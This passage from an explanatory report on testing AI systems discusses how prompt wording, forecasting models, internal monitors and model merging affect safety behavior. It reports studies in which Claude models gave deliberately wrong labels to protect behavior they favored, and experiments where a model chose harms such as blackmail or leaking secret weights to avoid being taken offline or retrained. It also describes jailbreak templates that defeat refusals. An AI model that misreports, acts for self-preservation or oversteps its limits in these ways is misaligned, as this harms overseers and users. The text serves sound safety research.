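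A change that carries no such information is more worrying. Jaipersaud and Creager predict models' choices between goals and harms by adding up separately measured priorities. They note that, in ConflictScope, models' priorities shift when the models write open answers instead of picking from a list. The clinic's developer should therefore not rely on a multiple-choice test of the assistant's priorities.

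In the best-controlled experiment on wording, Lynch and colleagues had models judge 18 transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, so the right label was always "non-compliant". They varied one sentence in the prompt, which said how a company would use the labels. When it said the correct label would train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The error rate was 16.7% when the sentence said the opposite label would have this effect, and 27.8% without it. For Opus 4.8, the same reversal lowered the error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

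A single sentence changed the results by creating or removing a conflict between labeling accurately and protecting behavior that the model favored. This is the four-cell design with the transcripts held constant, and the result suggests a priority that nobody intended to teach. A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, largely because the model then declined to give a valid label in about three-quarters of cases. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to prioritize.

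Chance accounts for part of almost every rate in this section. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models changed their verdicts about 14% of the time when they judged the same pair of answers again. The rate was zero on many questions and 56% on one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judging a list of criteria together instead of separately changed 11.6% to 24.3% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating an identical request changed more than half as many verdicts as that switch did, although the repeats covered only some of the cases.

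Liao and colleagues show how to subtract the part due to chance. If f is the probability of each possible verdict (yes, no or unsure) with the whole list and m is its probability from separate rules, then

expected disagreement = disagreement between identical repeats + ½ Σ (f − m)²

where the sum runs over the three verdicts. Suppose a judge says yes 20% of the time with the whole list and 80% of the time from separate rules, and otherwise says no. The two verdicts will disagree 68% of the time, of which 32 points are chance and 36 come from the different context. In their experiments, the chance part stayed low and roughly constant as the list grew, so it can't explain why inconsistency kept rising.

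Chance is harder to exclude in the workplace simulations. A result of 13 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The runs also differ from one another, because another model plays the people in each simulation and its messages vary. GPT-5.5's mixed behavior might reflect those differences as much as randomness in its own choices.

All three explanations can be true of the same model. The weaker the learned priority, the more the model's choice between the rules depends on wording and chance. If the clinic's assistant told the sister to call an ambulance in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate on that exact message could still be as high as 16%. Testing 20 different phrasings would give better evidence than repeating one phrasing 20 times, because it would also show whether the warning depends on how she words the message.

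## Forecasting untested choices from separately measured preferences and internal features

Testing 20 phrasings of the sister's message would show how the assistant handles a conflict between one instruction and one danger. But the clinic may give many instructions, and each could conflict with many dangers. If the developer could measure how much weight the assistant gives to each instruction and each danger, and calculate from those weights what it will do when they conflict, far less testing would be needed. Jaipersaud and Creager tried this with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In each of their conflicts, the model can preserve a goal only by causing a particular harm.

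### Two scales and a formula

They wrote 14 goals and 18 harms, which make 252 possible conflicts. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. Two of them, resisting retraining of the model's harmless preferences and serving American interests, come from earlier safety experiments. The harms fall into six categories, such as deception, coercion and sabotage. The mildest include sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider, and the worst include canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

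They first measured the model's preferences about goals and harms separately. For each of the 91 pairs of goals, they asked the model which would be worse to lose. For each pair of harms, they asked which would be worse to commit, adding four reference outcomes to extend the scale. They asked each question in ten versions, using five wordings with the options in both orders.

A Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into one score per item, much as chess ratings turn results into one number per player. The probability that the model judges item i worse than item j is

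P(i worse than j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The scores, fitted to best reproduce all the answers, matched the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons. When Jaipersaud and Creager left some comparisons out of the fitting, the scores still predicted the direction of 93% and 96% of them, respectively.

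Next, Jaipersaud and Creager presented the conflicts themselves. Each prompt named the goal and the harm, offered "perform the action" and "refuse" as options A and B, and asked for one letter. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a number called a logit for every possible next word. Jaipersaud and Creager subtracted the logit of the refusal letter from the logit of the harm letter and called the result the margin. The margin is positive when the model favors the harm letter, and σ(margin) is the probability that it picks that letter if it must pick one of the two. The margin has no upper limit, unlike a percentage, so effects on it can add.

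The forecast is an additive model:

margin = a + b × (goal score) − c × (harm score)

Only a, b and c come from the conflicts. As an invented example, let a = 1, b = 3 and c = 3.5, and measure scores in standard deviations from the average. For a goal one standard deviation more important than average and a harm half a standard deviation worse than average, the margin is 1 + 3 − 1.75 = 2.25, which gives a 90% chance of choosing harm. If the harm is two standard deviations worse than average, the margin is −3 and the chance is about 5%.

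### How well the formula did

Jaipersaud and Creager fitted the formula to some conflicts and predicted the margins of the others. They scored these predictions with R², the share of the variation in margins that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average margin would score about zero.

| Prediction from | Numbers fitted to the conflicts | R² on held-out conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal score alone | 2 | .234 |
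| Harm score alone | 2 | .302 |
| Both scores, added | 3 | .558 |
| Both scores, with an interaction | 4 | .592 |
| A free effect for each goal and harm, added | 31 | .810 |
| Free effects with a simple interaction | 63 | .888 |

The additive formula did almost as well when they withheld every conflict involving a given goal (.544) or a given harm (.557). This is the most encouraging result for the clinic's developer, who could ask the assistant to compare a new instruction with old ones, use the answers to place it on the scale, and then forecast conflicts in which the instruction has never appeared.

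The free effects in the last two rows are estimated from the conflicts themselves, so they can't predict anything about a new goal or harm. They do show that most of what the formula misses is still additive, since giving each item its own effect raises R² to .810. Comparing a goal with other goals evidently doesn't fully reveal how strongly it affects the model's choice. Interactions account for a smaller but not negligible part, raising R² from .810 to .888.

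Some people refuse to trade a human life for anything, and a model might treat some harms the same way. Jaipersaud and Creager looked for this by letting each category of harm shift the margin by its own amount. R² rose only to .590, so no whole category seems to be protected this way, though a single harm still could be.

The formula predicted conflicts that weren't used to fit it, but the researchers had already collected all the margins when they split them into fitting and test sets. They tested only one model, and the main baselines were the two single-score formulas, which are easy to beat.

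### The same conflict in other settings

Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether the model acts in line with its answers. They inserted the answer letter themselves, then asked the model to act by calling one of two tools. After the harm letter, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after the refusal letter. In this narrow setting, the answer was a strong predictor of the action.

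The agreement weakened when 94 of the conflicts were placed in short fictional scenarios. The new margin was roughly −7.5 + 1.1 × (old margin), so the scenarios moved the model toward refusal by a fairly constant amount. Much of the order of the conflicts stayed the same, with a rank correlation of .69. Results from the bare prompts could therefore identify many of the riskier conflicts, but they greatly overestimated how often the model would pick harm in the scenarios.

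Changing only the form of the reply had the opposite effect. The average probability of harm was 37.5% when the model had to answer with a letter. It chose harm in 47.8% of replies when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. Multiple-choice answers would therefore have badly underestimated how often the model chooses harm when it uses tools.

The last experiments came closest to the workplace simulations in which models chose blackmail. The model worked through a simulated mailbox, and the researchers varied how much of the conflict it had to discover. The harmful rate is the product of two others, the share of runs that ended in either harm or refusal and the share of those that ended in harm:

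| What the model is given | Ended in harm or refusal | Harmful share of those | Harmful share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open messages and a note naming the harmful action | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
| Open messages only | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| An unopened mailbox | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs with an unopened mailbox, the model neither did the harm nor refused it. In one run, it listed the inbox, opened a message unrelated to the conflict, and closed the task. The harmful rate was 2.8% mostly because the model rarely reached the choice. A more thorough agent with the same preferences would presumably find the conflict more often, so its harmful rate could be higher.

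The fall in the harmful share among runs that reached a choice is less certain. It might not hold for other goals and harms, and in 25 of the 94 conflicts, no run that started from an unopened mailbox reached a choice. The labels are also imperfect, because another language model assigned them and its labels matched a researcher's on 25 of 30 runs.

### Looking inside the network

A developer can measure a network's preferences separately and combine the results. The developer can do the same with the network's internal activity, which might reveal a coming failure before any test does.

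An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, train a small function to predict a network's representation of a whole expression, such as "jump twice", from its representations of "jump" and "twice". The homomorphism error is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual representations. A low error should mean that the network builds its representation of the whole from those of the parts.

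An and Du trained small transformers from scratch on commands like those in SCAN, with between 0 and 15 meaningless words inserted, and tested them on longer commands. More meaningless words brought a higher homomorphism error and lower accuracy, and a curve fitted to the results had an R² of .73. This is higher than Jaipersaud and Creager's .558 but is weaker evidence, because An and Du fitted the curve to accuracies they had already seen and didn't test it on others. Accuracy also fell only from about 47% to 42%, and they didn't compare homomorphism error with a simpler predictor, such as the number of meaningless words, which drove both the error and the accuracy.

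The evidence goes beyond correlation, because networks trained to keep the error low had significantly better accuracy (p = .023). The measure may therefore capture something that matters. But in that training, the representation of "jump twice" is defined as the average of the two representations that the small function receives. A function that averages its inputs would have zero error whatever the network had learned, so it is unclear how much composition is involved.

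To find a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a character trait such as dishonesty, researchers typically compare the activity when the network shows the trait with the activity when it doesn't. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A direction therefore stays meaningful long enough to be useful in a forecast.

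Some of these forecasts come during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares predicted with observed changes in traits over successive stretches of training and reports a correlation of .9993 across three runs. Without the first stretch, the correlation falls to .897. When one early change is large and the others are small, almost any sensible prediction can correlate highly with the observed changes. The lower figure is still a strong result, but forecasts made during training help a developer monitoring a run more than one deciding whether to start it.

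*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also monitors models during training, using seven trait directions to detect broad misalignment in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. The most useful traits differed between models. When the researchers searched for the best set of three traits in each of three models, the sets had no trait in common. A warning system tuned on one model may therefore track the wrong traits in another.

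Forecasts made before any training are rarer and less accurate. In work on emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues used a model's activity on test questions to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly Qwen models with 32 billion parameters later answered those questions. The relationship disappeared when they shuffled the scores. But they fitted the predictor to scores from after the fine-tuning and tested it on other questions, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model and grade many of its answers before using it.

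The method in *From Data to Behavior* needs no fine-tuning and took between a tenth and a quarter of the computing time that fine-tuning would have. It predicted a behavior that simple searches of the training data missed, but it greatly underestimated how often the behavior would occur.

A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when nothing in the text relates to the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that geometric measures of a network, taken before training, failed to predict which traits would spread this way when the traits were sampled fairly. The measures had seemed to work only because of how the researchers had picked the traits. A scan could find traits carried by particular words almost perfectly, but only after training, when the model already had them.

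### Predicting what training will do

The clinic's developer may want to know how far a change in one field will reach into others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives a simple rule for this, based on models fine-tuned to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in one field:

probit(rate in another field) = a + b × probit(rate in the trained field)

The probit function converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. With invented values of −1 for a and 1 for b, a trait that appeared in 84% of replies in the trained field would appear in 50% elsewhere, and one that appeared in 16% would appear in about 2%. The relationship often held across families of models, but to use it a developer needs a and b, which come from models already measured in both fields.

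Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict a system's preferences from its whole training history. Their experiment is part of a research agenda called developmental cognitive interpretability, which aims to explain how goals and values change during training well enough to predict the result of an untried training sequence. This agenda would calculate a model's preferences in advance, whereas Jaipersaud and Creager have to measure them in the finished model.

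The evidence so far comes from agents trained in mazes. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on another object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which one it went for. The choices were consistent even though nothing in the training required this, and one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairings.

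The method treats an object's score as the sum of a value for its color and a value for its shape. Training on an object raises its score to a fixed level and raises the scores of other objects in proportion to their similarity to it. If shape counts three times as much as color, all values start at zero, and training raises the red cross to 4 (again, invented numbers), a blue cross gets 3 and a red ring gets 1. An agent choosing between those two should pick the blue cross with probability σ(3 − 1), or 88%. In the fitted version, shape did usually count for more than color. Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features the new object lacked.

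The method has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted them on agents that had trained on one object, then predicted the choices of agents that had trained on two. The method predicted better than random guessing, a version that used only the last stage of training, and a version that allowed interactions between features. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the method may not capture much of the effect of order.

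This is a fairly demanding test because the predicted agents had a kind of training history that wasn't included in the fitting. But all the agents used one small network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each history. The additive scores also suit objects that are just a color plus a shape. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for language models, and it's far from obvious which features of a conversation would correspond to "red" and "cross".

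### Letting a model make the forecast

A language model can also read a description of the training and forecast its effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions of the tests, but not the results, and asked how training one tendency would change others. Its forecasts had a correlation of about .35 with the actual changes, and .32 when it was told to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people. Evidence from other models predicted the changes better than any of Claude's forecasts, whether the researchers had fine-tuned those models in the same way or only instructed a model to show the tendency.

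Training a forecaster specifically to predict a model's behavior seems to help. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a forecaster to predict how OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers would change when its input changed, and how consistent they would be when the model ran again. On a held-out part of a fact-checking dataset, the forecaster scored .565 on one measure of the first task, against .322 for GPT-5.4, which had no such training. On the second task, the scores were .311 and .223. These tasks test the stability of answers more than dispositions, but GPT-5.4 is a strong baseline.

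Researchers have also trained models to predict their own behavior after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on slightly harmful advice in one field, such as careers, and recorded how the copies answered questions in another, such as finance. They then trained the original model to give the same answers after only reading some of the harmful examples. On fields left out of this training, a model with four billion parameters made better predictions than a model that read the same examples without the training, but a model with half a billion did worse than a simple average of the copies' results. It is still unclear whether models can predict generalization that would surprise people, because a person who had seen a few of these results could probably have guessed the rest. The researchers tried to set up surprising cases, but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion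 parameters.

Any such forecaster should have to outperform a simple baseline that looks at what the same training data did to other models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which predicts misalignment if most of the reference models became misaligned after the same training. It also holds out the five most capable of its 17 models, along with some of the datasets, so the forecaster has to predict how a stronger model will respond to new data. A developer about to upgrade the clinic's assistant faces the same problem.

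### Rare and severe actions

The clinic can tolerate a forecast that is somewhat wrong about how often the assistant gives the opening hours. It needs much more accuracy for an action that would be disastrous even once in a thousand conversations, and a forecast that explains half the variance isn't accurate enough.

Suppose the margins have a standard deviation of 5. An R² of .558 then leaves a typical error of 5 × √(1 − .558), or about 3.3. If the formula predicts a margin of −7 for some conflict, the forecast probability of harm is about one in 1,100. But if the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 60 conflicts with this forecast will have a true margin above zero, where harm is the likelier choice. The average chance of harm across all conflicts with this forecast is about 3%, some 35 times the forecast.

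The errors don't cancel because a probability near zero can rise much more than it can fall. A margin 3.3 higher than predicted multiplies the odds of harm by 27, while one 3.3 lower only makes a small chance smaller. Even with an R² of .888, the average probability of harm would be about four times the forecast. A forecaster could allow for the scatter and report 3%, but would still not know which conflict in the group was the dangerous one.

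Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment also provides little evidence about rare harm, because harm was common in it. With the bare prompts, the model was almost certain to choose harm in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost certain to refuse in 62. A formula can score well on such data by separating those two groups, without accurately distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm from a one-in-a-million chance.

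In principle, the margin is a good tool for measuring small probabilities, since it can distinguish those two rates without millions of test runs. But it measures them in only one format. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending secret model weights to an outsider. The probability of harm was 84% with the bare prompt and below 0.1% in all ten versions that added a fictional scenario. When the researchers kept the scenario but asked the model to give its next step in a sentence instead of answering with a letter, it chose to send the weights in all ten replies.

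A developer can still use the forecast to rank conflicts by risk before running any of them. Explaining half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .75 between predicted and actual margins, so testing the conflicts with the highest predicted margins first would find dangerous cases faster than testing at random. If a conflict's harm would be severe, the developer would have to test it directly even when the forecast is low, with the assistant replying in the same form and using the same tools as it will at the clinic.

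## Merged models and combined adapters: what happens to safety training

Developers can also combine components after training by doing arithmetic on the weights. Suppose the clinic runs an open model, and the assistant's developer downloads one set of weight changes that teaches the model medicine and another that improves its Vietnamese. The publishers tested each set on its own. The developer adds both to the assistant and wants to know whether it will still refuse harmful requests and follow the clinic's rules.

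### Adding changes to a base model

*Model merging* makes one model by arithmetic on the weights of several. The models usually start from the same base model and differ only in their later training. If θ₀ is the base model's list of weights and θᵢ is the list after training on task i, the difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ records what that training changed. Researchers call τᵢ a task vector. A merge is the base plus a weighted sum of such changes:

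θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

With two tasks, setting both λs to ½ averages the two trained models, and setting both to 1 adds the changes in full.

An *adapter* is a small set of weights trained for one purpose and added to a base model whose weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin tables have a short side of 32, LoRA stores about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Attaching two adapters at once adds both products to the base table, so the formula above also describes combined adapters.

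As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request whenever an internal refusal score is above zero. The base model's score is +2, and the medical and Vietnamese adapters each lower it by 1.2.

| What the developer attaches | Refusal score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2 | Refuses |
| Either adapter alone | 2 − 1.2 = +0.8 | Refuses |
| The average of the two | 2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = +0.8 | Refuses |
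| Both in full | 2 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.4 | Complies |

A tester who recorded only refusals would see every component pass and the combination fail. Recording the scores could have let the tester predict this failure, because the score follows an additive model exactly.

Real models may not be this linear. Suppose the score is 2 − a × b, where a and b are two weights that are both zero in the base model. One adapter sets a to 2 and the other sets b to 2. Each alone leaves the score at +2, so even a tester who could see the scores would find no effect, but both together lower it to −2. The two adapters change different weights, so their task vectors are perpendicular. For small changes, the interaction between two task vectors is approximately τ₁ᵀHτ₂, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, and this can be large even when the vectors are perpendicular.

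### One misaligned component

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues merged specialist models using several popular methods. They gave the merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a classifier called Llama Guard labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. The merged models inherited misalignment along with expertise, so one misaligned component could make the merged model unsafe. To prevent this, the researchers generated artificial safety examples and used them when optimizing the merge, treating safety as one more skill to preserve.

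*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes this result more broadly, saying Hammoud and colleagues found that merges can be highly misaligned even when each component is safe. The tables in the 2024 paper show only harm spreading from a component that already had it, as the subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, suggests. The clinic's developer could guard against a bad component by testing each one, but would need to test the merge to guard against a harmful interaction between safe ones.

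A component without safety training can also weaken the refusals of one that has it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse. As the pretrained version's share of the merge grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the pretrained model's level, between 43% and 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper concludes that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model. The product example above shows that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, and the safety of a model with no safety training would be a very low standard for a clinic anyway.

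### Two safe components and a worse merge

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small model, each fine-tuned for safety. They trained one copy to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests. They weighted the copies equally and tried four merging methods. Linear averaging is the formula above with both λs at ½, and SLERP averages along a curve instead of a straight line. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes have opposite signs, keeps those on the side with the larger total. DARE-TIES drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

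| Model | Harm level rated correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

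All four merges preserved refusal but not the ability to rate harm. The merged models scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four levels, so they were probably refusing or otherwise failing to give a rating. A developer who tested only refusals would have judged all four merges successful.

The two task vectors were almost exactly perpendicular (their cosine similarity was 0.011), so the training runs hadn't pulled the weights in opposite directions. But the change from refusal training was four to five times as large at every layer. Refusal training used about 262,000 examples, while rating training used 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to this difference in size. But when they retrained the refusing copy on only 9,000 examples, three of the four merges still rated at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES recovered to 20.0%, but its refusal rate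 fell to 29.2%. Size therefore seems to explain part of the collapse, but probably not all of it. The study used one very small model. It also never varied the merge weights, so a better mixture may exist.

This failure differs from the one in the invented example because the merged model became less discerning, not more compliant. At the clinic, a component that refuses to discuss medication could override one that can tell a dangerous headache from a harmless one. The sister would then get a refusal, even though both components were safety measures.

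### Domain adapters without refusals

People who publish specialist adapters often give no thought to refusals. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters in eight professional domains, including medicine and law, for seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With an ordinary domain adapter attached, the models gave harmful answers to 69.8% of harmful prompts. With an adapter trained on the same domain data mixed with safety examples, the rate was 1.4%.

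Arazzi and colleagues deliberately started from pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, so these figures show how much safety an adapter can add, not how much it can remove. Ordinary adapters added little. When the researchers trained domain adapters on instruction-tuned models instead, the rate of harmful answers was 54%.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested whether four instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters kept their safety training after further training on harmless data. They trained adapters for each model on school mathematics and, separately, on medical questions, and compared how often the models gave harmful answers to prompts from the DirectHarm benchmark before and after. Harmful answers became more common in all eight cases, by between 6 and 23 percentage points. The largest rise was in Llama-2-7B-Chat after mathematics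 training, from 5.0% to 27.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 11.3% to 23.5% after medical training.

So each adapter in this experiment, like those in the invented example, lowers the refusal score somewhat without eliminating refusals. Djuhera and colleagues didn't attach the mathematics and medical adapters together, so their experiment doesn't show whether the losses add up.

### Merges that keep refusing

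Merging a harmless skill into a model doesn't always make the model less safe. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges by combining three base models, two components, four merging methods and five merge strengths. One component was an ordinary mathematics adapter and the other was a public fine-tune with refusals removed. They measured how often each merged model complied with 400 harmful prompts, counting a reply as compliance only if two classifiers both judged it harmful.

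The mathematics adapter did not raise the compliance rate of the two models with strong safety training. Qwen2.5-7B went from 20% to as low as 9%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 17% to as low as 7%. These drops came mostly from how the classifiers scored copyright requests, so the safer conclusion is that refusals held steady. The component without refusals raised Qwen's rate to 61% and Llama's to 54%. Mistral-7B had weaker safety training and complied with 48% of the prompts before merging. Both components raised its rate, to between 51% and 65%.

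The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, differing by at most 3.5 points. For these components, the choice of what to merge mattered much more than the merging method.

A merged model's score on fixed prompts was a poor guide to how it responds to a determined user. Ma and colleagues also put the same kinds of request inside publicly known *jailbreak* templates, which are worded to get past a refusal. Gemma-2-9B with a mathematics adapter had complied with only 2% of the plain prompts, the lowest rate of the six models they tested this way, but it complied with 60% of the templated ones. Phi-4-mini complied with 14% in both tests. Safety training shows the same weakness when familiar requests arrive in unfamiliar forms. Merging didn't cause it in Gemma's case, because Gemma had already complied with 64% of the templated prompts without the adapter.

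Ma and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights that could be checked without prompts. They used the difference between each base model and a version with its refusals removed to define a "safety subspace", a small set of directions in the weights. Then they computed what share of each component's change lay within it. The share was about 99% for the component without refusals, partly because they had defined the subspace using the same kind of model. It was about 0.1% for the mathematics adapter.

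The sign was much less reliable for other components. A general instruction-following adapter had a share of 3.4%, but merging it raised Qwen's rate of harmful compliance from 20% to 28%. Merging another model, which had lost its refusals through further training instead, raised the rate to 47%. That model's share was only 0.1%, the same as the mathematics adapter's, so a developer screening components by this measure would have accepted it.

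### Repairing the merge

Several methods try to keep the skill and restore the refusals. They differ in which part of the sum they change.

SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, changes only some layers of the network. It compares an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version to find, for each layer, the direction in which safety training moved the weights. It then measures how closely the adapter's change follows that direction. If the similarity falls below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the layer's change with a mixture:

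ΔW = α × (task adapter's change) + (1 − α) × (safety adapter's change)

The other layers keep the task adapter's change in full. The developer needs a safety adapter for this, but can train it once on public examples and reuse it for other tasks. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after medical training show what it costs in comparison with other repairs:

| Version | Harmful answers | Medical questions correct |
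|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| Medical adapter | 12.5% | 72.6% |
| Safety examples mixed into the training | 12.2% | 71.2% |
| Adapter's change projected onto the safety direction | 10.7% | 71.4% |
| A harmful model's changes subtracted from every layer | 5.8% | 57.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.1% | 72.2% |

Subtracting a harmful model's changes restored nearly all the safety but lost most of the medical skill. SafeMERGE kept the skill and recovered slightly more than half of the lost safety. It did better on other models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics, harmful answers fell from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the rate before training, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. Djuhera and colleagues seem to have chosen the threshold using the same benchmark, which may make these figures look slightly better than they should. All the figures were also measured on fixed prompts.

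MergeAlign, from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, changes no layers selectively. It adds an alignment vector, which is the difference between an instruction-tuned model and its pretrained version, to the domain vector:

θ = θ₀ + τ(domain) + τ(alignment)

Since θ₀ + τ(alignment) is the instruction-tuned model, this is the same as adding the domain vector to a model that already refuses harmful requests. For a medical expert based on Llama-3-8B, 99.67% of the merged model's answers on a safety benchmark were safe, and it scored 61.33 on medical tests. Three versions of safety training applied directly to the expert gave between 81.46% and 89.55% safe answers, with medical scores between 58.58 and 60.29. The finance results were similar, and a model specialized in code also became safer with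 little loss of performance. But for a mathematics model, the same sum lowered both safety and mathematical skill. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in weights. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the loss of safety. Their main tests used an instruction-tuned model with nearly perfect safety scores, so merging with a less safe one might help less.

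AlignMerge, from Roy and colleagues, treats merging as constrained optimization. It looks for a change to the base model that keeps three penalties small. The first grows with distance from the specialist models, so that the merged model retains their skills. The second grows with movement in directions to which safe behavior is sensitive. In the paper's simplified example, one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and the other of 1, so moving two units gives a penalty of 36 in the first and 4 in the second. The third penalty applies only when a measure of alignment falls below a chosen minimum.

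Roy and colleagues report that across five families of models, AlignMerge improved alignment and reduced toxicity compared with methods including SafeMERGE and MergeAlign, while matching or exceeding the best specialist on instruction-following and reasoning. They measure alignment by how cleanly safe and unsafe prompts separate in the network's internal activity. AlignMerge optimizes this measure directly, so the improvement is weak evidence that the merged models are safer, and the reduction in toxicity is better evidence. The method also penalizes merges that fall below a minimum alignment score, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that they stay above it.

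Arazzi and colleagues found why one fixed correction may not work for every adapter. For each domain, they subtracted the ordinary adapter from the version trained with safety examples to get the correction that would make the ordinary adapter safe. The corrections for different domains were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. They therefore trained a separate network to read an adapter's weights and produce a correction for it. This reduced harmful answers from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' domain knowledge. On 14 adapters published by others, the improvement was smaller, from 49.2% to 34.9%. The method needs no examples from the adapter's publisher, but someone must first train the correcting network for each base model.

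Merging can also balance several broad qualities instead of adding safety to a skill. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) examines merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as an alternative to training one model on mixed data. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merging models to suit different human preferences could degrade the text they wrote even when overall performance appeared to improve. It covers three popular merging methods and sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with removing unwanted behavior, where aggressive removal often damages fluency and cautious removal may leave the behavior in place. It lists transferring clinical expertise without losing safety as an open problem.

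### What component tests can certify

Testing the components is most informative when one of them fails, because a misaligned component is a good reason to expect an unsafe merge. How unsafe the merge is depends on that component's weight in the sum. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the component without refusals raised Qwen's rate of harmful compliance from 20% to 26% at a strength of 0.2, and to 61% at full strength. A weakness in the base model is also likely to persist, as it did in Gemma. The clinic's developer should therefore test the base model at least as thoroughly as the adapters, including with disguised requests.

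When every component passes, the developer learns much less. If the tests produce graded scores, the developer can add up the losses and see whether the total comes close to the point where the model stops refusing. This forecast assumes that the losses add, which testing the components separately can't confirm. Separately trained prompt blocks each worked alone but failed when combined, and a pair of adapters could fail the same way.

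Merging takes no training, so the developer can build the combination in minutes and test it directly. The test results no longer apply if the developer changes the base model, a component, a component's strength or the merging method.

The tests must also measure more than refusals. If the developer merged the medical and Vietnamese adapters into the assistant and it refused every question about medication, it would get a perfect score on a list of harmful requests. The developer could catch this problem with the sister's text by scoring whether the reply told her to call an ambulance.

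## Choosing which combinations to test

A developer can build a merged model in minutes, but there are far too many kinds of conversation to test it on them all. Software engineers have long had the same problem, because a program with many settings may fail only when particular settings occur together. One solution is combinatorial testing, which uses a small set of tests that together include every combination of a few settings at a time.

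### Factors, values and covering arrays

A *factor* is something the tester varies, such as the language of a conversation, and its *values* are the options, such as Spanish or Arabic. Three on-off switches are three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to try every pair of settings:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
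| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

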